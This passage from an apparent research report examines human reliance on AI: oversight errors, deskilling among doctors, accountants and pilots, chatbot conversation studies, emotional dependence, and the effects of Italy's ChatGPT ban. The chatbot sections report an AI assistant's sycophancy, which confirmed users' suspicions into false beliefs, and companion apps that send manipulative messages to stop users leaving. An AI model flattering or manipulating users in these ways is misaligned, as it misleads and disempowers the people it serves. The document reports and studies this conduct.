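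Shaw and Nave's results show how oversight could make decisions worse. If a system made 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, an overseer who behaved like the people in their first experiment would overrule about 10 of the wrong decisions (20%) and 69 of the right ones (7%), introducing far more errors than she removed. At those rates, she could improve the results only if the system were wrong more than about 27% of the time. With the bonus and feedback, the threshold falls to about 16%. This is only an illustration, because real overseers should know their field and might overrule fewer right decisions if the system were usually right.

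Supporters of oversight can reply that people add most when they have information the system lacks. A caseworker may know that an applicant missed an appointment because she was in hospital, while the software records only the absence. The puzzle experiments don't test this kind of knowledge. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. Oversight is therefore most promising where the overseer has better information or judgement than the system, and AI progress may make such cases rarer.

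Overseers can also be useful without correcting many individual decisions. If a benefits system rejects every applicant from one town, an official who notices the pattern can stop the system. People affected by a decision may also want someone who can hear their side and answer for the result. These are good reasons to keep a human in charge even when the system is more accurate, but they apply only if the overseer has enough time to look into a case and the authority to stop the system.

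Green proposes requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Employers could test their staff's oversight by planting errors in their own systems, as researchers do in experiments. Airports already test luggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. A bank could plant wrong recommendations among real loan applications, intercept them before they affected a customer, and count how many its staff overruled. It would also need to count how many correct recommendations they rejected, because staff who overruled everything would catch every planted error.

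## Professions that have worked with automation for months or decades

A person who overrules an automated system may then have to do the work herself, perhaps for the first time in years. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explained why she might struggle. Engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Without the routine work, people get out of practice, yet they usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

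Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. A practised operator can move a process to a new operating level with a few well-timed adjustments. Someone out of practice overcorrects, and then cannot tell whether the strange readings come from the original fault or from his own mistakes. He may also not have a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm has no time for that. Even an operator who has kept his skills can therefore perform badly when he has to take over suddenly.

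The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. She proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to cover general strategies as well. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the fewest chances to practise. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual for practice.

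Her paper is an argument supported by early experiments, and it doesn't estimate how much skill people lose. Later researchers have tried to measure the loss in several professions.

### Doctors in Poland before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

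*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before it was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, so that doctors had time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

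Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648). The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the rate fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind) stayed at about six per 100 examinations, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

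The comparison was not randomised, because the centres assigned AI to dates only after it arrived. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and for whether they were over 60. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences between the two groups.

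The results with AI switched on also make it plausible that the patients had changed. With AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 22.4% without it and 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points. If the patients had stayed the same, AI should have lifted the rate well above 28.4%, unless the doctors had become worse even with its help. The researchers suggest that exposure to AI may instead have lowered unassisted performance in those earlier trials too, which would have made AI look more useful than it was.

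A heavier workload could have made doctors hurry. They did more diagnostic examinations, but they had stopped doing screening examinations, so they may not have been busier overall. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they hurried.

Doctors may also have paid less attention, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that using AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues (2022), in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI.

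Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. The doctors had decades of experience, and in the second period they still did 47% of the examinations in the study without AI. They did nearly as many unassisted examinations as before, though this count leaves out screening.

The five female doctors did about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in the detection rate. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. With so few doctors, this is weak evidence of a difference between men and women. People with unusually high results in one period tend to have more ordinary results in the next, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

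### Criticism and follow-up studies

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused deskilling, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation among the other possible causes. It found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only this study.

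Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors might be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. They recommended scheduled practice with AI off, and separate checks on how doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials now needed to establish whether the effect was real.

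The best follow-up so far comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth, adenoma or not) of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones, but the changes within each row are informative.

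| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Later, with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Individual rates fell for six doctors, rose for five and hardly changed for two.

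Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Other explanations are also possible. AI made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even when it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced ones had many more months to learn by the final phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The results for the experienced group are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

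A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with a temporary effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Doctors there also used AI for some patients and not for others, yet their unassisted detection rate did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those who started with high rates continued to improve without AI. As in Norway, ordinary learning over such a long period could have hidden a loss of skill.

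The detection rate may also not reflect how well doctors find cancer. A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that AI may draw their attention to small, mostly harmless growths. But the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancers.

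The colonoscopy studies give some reason to think that doctors who have AI on some days can become less watchful on the days they work without it. They don't establish that months of use destroy an experienced doctor's skill, and the Norwegian results suggest that any loss is probably modest once the AI is gone.

### Accountants who lost their software

The clearest case of forgetting comes from a system that did not use AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT service firm whose managers dropped a program that handled accounting for fixed assets, which are things a company keeps for years, such as vehicles and machinery. Accountants have to record how the value of these assets falls over time. The firm's accountants had used the program for more than a decade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports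 that when it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Dropping the program disrupted the accountants' daily work and the firm's procedures. While the program was running, the accounts got done, so nobody had a reason to notice that the accountants had lost skills. The managers therefore discovered some of the consequences of dropping it only after they had decided to do so. Testing the accountants without the program beforehand, as in the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues mention, could have revealed them.

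Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the coping strategies that the employees and the company used to recover from the disruption. The firm's recovery is a modestly encouraging sign that dependence on automation can be reversed in practice, but a firm can recover without its staff relearning anything, for instance by buying another program or hiring someone who already knows the work. Only a later test without software would show that the accountants themselves had regained the skill.

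The researchers studied one firm, which they chose because it exposed something that normally stays hidden. The study is good evidence that such forgetting can happen, but it cannot show how common it is. Some of the trouble may also have come from rebuilding procedures, which a firm that drops a program has to do even if its staff remember everything.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with autopilots for decades. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed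 instrument. How well they retained these skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was in control.

Hand-flying skill can also decline. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported a larger study in which 126 airline pilots hand-flew a landing approach in a simulator. Pilots with less recent practice flew less precisely, including those on long-haul routes, who make few landings. The two results are compatible if pilots keep the basic skill but lose some precision. Bainbridge had predicted that fine control and timing would suffer most.

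Both studies tested pilots only once, so neither measured how much skill any individual had lost. Park and colleagues nevertheless use a 38% decline for pilots in their model, based on a report that 38% had failed simulator tasks. The share of pilots who fail a test is not their average loss of skill, because if every pilot got slightly worse at a task with a strict pass mark, many could fail it while keeping most of their ability.

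Even a small loss of skill can matter when a pilot has to take over suddenly, because there may be no time to look up a forgotten procedure, as an accountant usually can. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had only a few minutes to work out what was happening, at night and with unreliable instruments. They pulled the aircraft into a stall and failed to recover, and all 228 people on board died.

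### Whether recurrent training works

Aviation has adopted both of Bainbridge's remedies. Airline captains in the United States and Europe typically return to a simulator about every six months for training or a test. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, and ordered airlines to add simulator training in recovering from a full stall. Regulators require every airline to provide simulator training, so none can gain an advantage by skipping it.

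The evidence that this training works is reasonable but incomplete. In a 2013 study, Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies in a simulator, such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well when an emergency came the way they had practised it in training, but more slowly and erratically when it came unexpectedly, as a real one would.

Varied practice may help pilots handle surprises. In a simulator study published in 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained one group of ten pilots with predictable exercises and another ten with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group later responded better to a surprise. The trial was small and the test came soon after training, so it is weak evidence about how pilots would perform years later.

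There is less evidence about hand-flying on ordinary flights. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the 2013 advice changed anything. Flying has become much safer as automation has spread over the decades, so heavy reliance on automation is clearly compatible with safety. But aircraft, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved, and nobody knows how much of the gain came from training.

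Medicine has no comparable system. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. The Polish doctors were already working without AI nearly half the time. If their detection rate fell because they paid less attention, more practice without AI, the obvious remedy, might not help, and regular feedback on the growths they had missed might work better.

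### How the cases compare

Mental skills seem to fade more readily than physical ones. The pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill but struggled to track their position, and the accountants forgot procedures. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed research on skill decay and also found larger losses in mental tasks than in physical ones. Most work that people now hand to AI is mental, so the skills it requires will probably fade more than the pilots' hand-flying did.

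Satellite navigation automates another mental skill, but the long-term evidence on its effects is thin. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported testing 50 drivers and retesting only 13 of them three years later. Among those 13, people who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. The correlation was −0.68, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, count this among the evidence that unused abilities decline, though they accept that cause and effect could run the other way in studies of this kind. People may use GPS more because their sense of direction is getting worse.

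How fast skills fade is much less certain. If the Polish result is real, performance can drop within three months, but lower attention would explain such a quick change better than forgetting would. The accountants had more than ten years to forget, and nobody knows when they came to need the program.

Evidence about recovery is scarcer still. In Norway there was no clear loss to recover from, and nobody retrained the drivers or the pilots who did badly. Relearning is usually quicker than first learning, but Margondai and colleagues argue that this helps little in an emergency, when people need the skill before they have had time to relearn it. A hospital can give its doctors practice before a planned shutdown of an AI system, but not when the system fails during an examination.

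Studies of working professionals can reveal effects that a half-hour trial cannot. The trials with software engineers and pupils could detect missed learning but could hardly detect the loss of an established skill. The accountants lost their skills over years of disuse, and the loss mattered because a real firm needed the work done. However, studies of working professionals provide weaker evidence about cause. Over months or years, patients, colleagues, equipment and workloads change along with the automation, and people may leave the profession or choose how much to use the system. Random assignment would have controlled for the suspension of Poland's screening programme, because the suspension would have affected doctors with and without AI alike.

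Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. A hospital group could also introduce AI at its sites in random order over two years. It could then compare the unassisted work of doctors who already had AI with that of doctors still waiting for it. This would keep most of the realism of studying doctors in ordinary practice and give much better evidence about cause.

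Such a trial would still leave out the people Bainbridge worried about most, those who start work after automation is introduced. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the accounting study, told Lenharo that without hands-on experience, the next generation of programmers, accountants and lawyers may not understand the foundations of their work well. To test this, a profession needs to train some newcomers without AI while it still has teachers who learned that way.

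## What records of chatbot conversations show

Hospitals and airlines can measure how well doctors and pilots perform, but nobody measures how well people handle the private matters they take to chatbots, such as a quarrel with a partner or a worrying symptom. AI companies have records of these conversations, which show what people delegate to chatbots when no researcher has set the task, but seldom what they do afterwards.

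The most detailed study of chatbot conversation records is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, released in January 2026. It covers about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### What the Claude study measured

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. These correspond to the three parts of autonomy.

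Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. If the chatbot assures her that her sister is a narcissist, she may end up with a false belief. If she asks whether she is a bad person for staying angry and accepts its answer, she has delegated a value judgement. If it writes a message breaking off contact and she sends it unchanged, she has delegated an action that depends on her values.

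None of this proves that she has lost autonomy, because the message may express exactly what she means. The researchers therefore measured the *potential* for harm. They compare it to a doctor's power to mislead a patient, which exists even if the doctor never uses it. The doctor has this power because she controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what he understands about his illness.

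They also recorded four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely:

- *Vulnerability* means that the user is in distress or going through a crisis.
- *Attachment* means a strong emotional bond, such as treating the chatbot as a romantic partner.
- *Authority projection* means placing the chatbot's judgement above one's own.
- *Reliance and dependency* means needing the chatbot to get through daily life.

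The scale for reliance and dependency has four grades. At the lowest, the user treats the chatbot as one tool among many. In a mild case, the user might run every important email past the chatbot and worry all day after sending one without it. In a moderate case, the user struggles without the chatbot and becomes distressed when it is unavailable. In a severe case, the user cannot function without it and may ask it whether to shower or eat first.

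Under the grading instructions, long or frequent use does not count as dependency, and the key question is what happens when the AI is unavailable. This is close to the distinction between reliance and dependence. But a transcript contains only what users say about managing without the chatbot, and they can overestimate or underestimate how well they manage.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, first removed conversations that had little to do with autonomy, such as routine programming, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded each of these from none to severe on every measure. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

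### How common the risky conversations were

The table combines rates from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column applies the severe rates to 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues' cautious estimate for a large chatbot.

| Measure | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
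| Value judgements handed over | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Value-laden actions handed over | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 | 300,000 |
| Attachment | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 | 83,000 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 | 40,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 | 26,000 |

The last column counts conversations, so someone who discusses the same conspiracy theory in ten conversations in a day counts ten times. Its figures also depend on other chatbots having the same rates as Claude. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where the risk was lowest, and a chatbot that people use mainly for company could have much higher rates.

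About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three main measures, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software. The overall averages are therefore of little use for estimating the risk to someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss her marriage.

Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations. Such signs appeared in about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, and in about one in fifty with the same potential for actions against the user's values. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a false belief, and most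 of them expressed no regret. Users who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude often regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

These figures probably miss many cases, since users who regret sending a message may never tell the chatbot. The figures may also include some false positives, because the researchers checked this part of the grading on only a handful of examples.

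Users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and seldom objected to them. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote out romantic messages in full and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. False beliefs usually grew out of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, and seldom out of facts Claude had made up. A user would offer a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build on the confirmation. Most of these conversations escalated, while those about values or actions more often stayed at the same level.

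### The rise over time and the higher ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025.

Two models that Anthropic released in May, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, may have contributed to the rise, but it took several months, and a change in the model alone would probably have produced a sudden jump. The people giving feedback may also have changed. As Claude got better at programming, fewer programmers would have had a reason to report bad code, so personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. This cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within the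 riskiest topics. Within those topics, more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Following the same users for a year would help separate these explanations.

On all three main measures, users also gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent its messages and regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

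The ratings do not establish that people like having a chatbot decide for them, though companies that train on these ratings could still make the problem worse. A thumbs up covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Ratings of all conversations also improved, from 76% positive in October 2024 to 84% a year later. The riskier conversations were more common in the later months, so they would have looked more popular than average even if users had no preference for them. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this distortion.

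Sharma and colleagues tested the second part separately. Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers created 360 conversations in which a user invited a risky answer, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest changed the share of risky answers little. Training with such a model may therefore do little to encourage or prevent risky answers.

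One invented conversation shows how hard these judgements are. A tired user with a report due has not eaten by one in the afternoon, and asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. Two replies recommend eating first. The AI grader classed the one that gave firm instructions as disempowering, and the one that ended by asking what sounded more doable as harmless. But telling a hungry person to have lunch hardly reduces his autonomy. The researchers used more detailed criteria for real conversations, but those also rely on a model to distinguish ordinary advice from advice that is too directive.

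Sharma and colleagues also cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship.

### How reliable the grades are

To check the grading, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven measures, which gave 350 ratings to compare with those of Claude Opus 4.5. The model gave the same grade 74% of the time. It was within one grade 96% of the time, which the researchers describe as high agreement. Being within one grade is a generous standard on a four-point scale, because a model that graded every conversation as mild would meet it in every case except the severe ones.

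Grading conversations one level too high or too low can also change the headline figures. Moderate potential for false beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If the number of moderate conversations wrongly graded severe were a tenth of the number graded moderate, these errors would make up more than half of the severe group. The test was far too small to rule this out.

The results for authority projection contain clear mistakes. The model was supposed to ignore users who placed themselves above the AI, for example by making it call them "Master". Yet such behavior was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations it graded moderate or severe. In a test, the first filter made the opposite kind of error, discarding about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential on the three main measures. The rates are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude,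 and the researchers warn against treating them as precise.

The conversations are private, so outsiders cannot check them, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how its product looks. Still, the company published unflattering results, and the researchers released their grading instructions so that others could repeat the study on other chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* was also on the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

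A more serious limitation is that the researchers graded each conversation separately, so someone who opens a new chat for every decision could look like an occasional user. The records also leave out the rest of a person's life. They can't show whether a user who writes that she cannot cope without Claude is managing well at work, or whether one who never mentions needing it has stopped making decisions alone.

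### Emotional dependence on chatbots

People can also depend on a chatbot emotionally, to feel calm, understood or loved. They may not lose any skills, so a test of their work would miss this dependence. In the Claude study, users with moderate or severe attachment most often treated the chatbot as a substitute therapist, and romantic relationships were also common.

In 2025 OpenAI and MIT published a joint trial that measured emotional dependence with questionnaires. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), nearly 1,000 people took part for four weeks and were paid $100 each. The trial compared text with two kinds of voice chatbot, one neutral and one more engaging, and also compared personal, non-personal and open-ended conversations. MIT's fuller account is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

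People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were smaller and mixed. Personal conversations, for example, led to slightly more loneliness but somewhat less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

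A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include people without a chatbot. It assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. It had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The trial found no significant overall effect on people's social lives, though those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Participants chatted for only about ten minutes a day, and people assigned to a companion app may react differently from those who seek one out.

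Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a chatbot's design can create emotional dependence. In trials with more than 3,500 people, they randomly varied how strongly an AI system tried to build a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. The trials were too short to show whether the attachment lasts.

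Some companies seem to design their chatbots so that users become attached to them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages when people tried to say goodbye. Some messages made users feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at what they would miss. The messages kept people talking longer, but users' reactions to losing a chatbot are better evidence of whether they could do without it.

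People may also follow a chatbot's advice without being attached to the chatbot. In a British trial by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), about three-quarters of the people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. Luettgau and colleagues, like Kirk and colleagues, found no lasting benefit to well-being. If other users act on advice as readily, the Claude records probably miss most of what people do on a chatbot's advice, because they show an action only when the user mentions it.

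### Whole tasks or joint work

Most conversations with Claude concern work, study or practical tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tracks how much they delegate to it. In September 2025 the company reported that "directive" conversations, in which users delegate complete tasks, had risen from 27% to 39% of the total in less than a year.

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five types, which it combines into two groups. *Automation* covers conversations in which the user gives Claude a task to complete or does little more than report errors back to it. *Augmentation* covers those in which the user refines a draft with Claude, asks it to check something or learns from it. In November 2025, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.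 By February 2026, augmentation's share was 53%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

That headline about human oversight claims too much, and the percentages don't measure dependence. A user who asks for three rounds of changes counts as working jointly, even if she never checks the facts. Shaw and Nave's participants could have discussed a puzzle with the chatbot at length and still adopted its wrong answer. Delegation can also be harmless, as when someone asks Claude to alphabetize a list. A better model may also turn joint work into delegation by getting the task right the first time, which Anthropic suggests is one reason delegation rose in 2025.

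These percentages also leave out much of the work that people delegate most fully. Businesses can connect their own software directly to Claude, and Anthropic reports that most of this traffic is automated use. This share fell sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. One growing use is monitoring financial markets and proposing investments, largely without people taking part in the individual exchanges. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its sampling and began to report on both ordinary chats and Cowork, its tool for delegating longer office tasks. Later figures may therefore not be comparable with earlier ones, but they should cover more of the work that people leave Claude to do on its own.

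## What happened when an AI system was withdrawn

Bans and shutdowns provide the most direct evidence of whether people depend on an AI system. Most experiments take away a tool people have used for only a few minutes, while a ban or shutdown removes one they chose and made part of their work. It also affects people who would never have volunteered to stop using it.

Most withdrawals so far have been short, and users often had good reason to expect the system back. A programmer who thinks ChatGPT will return next month may put off a difficult job instead of learning to do it alone. These cases are therefore better evidence about the first weeks without AI than about giving it up for good.

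### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for internet addresses in Italy. The country's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, shortly after a security fault let some users see other people's chat histories. The service returned on April 28. DW reported that by then OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used people's data and given users some rights to opt out.

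The ban was a good natural experiment because it came as a surprise, so nobody could prepare, and the reason for it had nothing to do with how useful ChatGPT was. Researchers compared Italians with people in nearby countries who still had ChatGPT. If output fell by 8% in Italy and 2% in France over the same weeks, for example, they would attribute the six-point difference to the ban.

Programmers were the easiest group to study because many of them work in public on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published while Italy's ban on ChatGPT was still in force, tracked about 8,000 GitHub users. It reported that Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

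The 50% refers only to *releases*, finished versions of a program that other people can install. On an average day, only about 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban roughly halved that share. The broader measures of output did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of more than 36,000 users. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of people's work. However, Italians became about a third less likely to close an *issue*, which is a reported bug or a request for a change. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, were about 10% more likely to do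 some work there in the first two working days after the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their code. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users code with faults they could not recognise, or that it had distracted them.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. They measured productivity by counting new projects, changes to code and proposals to add code to a project. The table shows how productivity changed in Italy, relative to the other two countries and to the weeks before the ban.

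| Developers, by time on GitHub | During the ban | In the four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| All | −6.4% | −0.7% |
| Newest quarter | −15.2% | −8.5% |
| Middle half | −5.0% | −0.9% |
| Longest-standing quarter | +0.4% | +7.1% |

Only the falls during the ban for all developers and for the newest quarter are clearly distinguishable from chance. The evidence that new developers were still behind a month after ChatGPT returned is weaker (p < 0.1). Such a lag would be puzzling, because they could use ChatGPT again. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the ban disrupted how these developers worked. Some beginners may also have dropped a project when they got stuck and never gone back to it.

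Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, and they conclude that ChatGPT helps developers acquire skills. But this result is also only weakly significant, and Shen and Tamkin's trial with software engineers suggests that using a new language with ChatGPT is not the same as learning it.

### Why the two GitHub studies disagree

The studies differ most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that they did slightly better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that they did much worse. Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier study was too short, since programmers plan, write and test software over weeks. But the study's length can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly estimates put overall output 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days in which Kreitmeir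 and Raschky found no overall change.

The studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did. That difference in measurement doesn't seem to explain why their findings disagree, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they also counted activity. The disagreement remains partly unexplained, so neither estimate for beginners deserves much confidence.

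The weekly estimates don't show people steadily adapting. Output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday, fell on the Tuesday of the fourth week. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but some people probably also took the Monday off.

### Financial analysts and share prices

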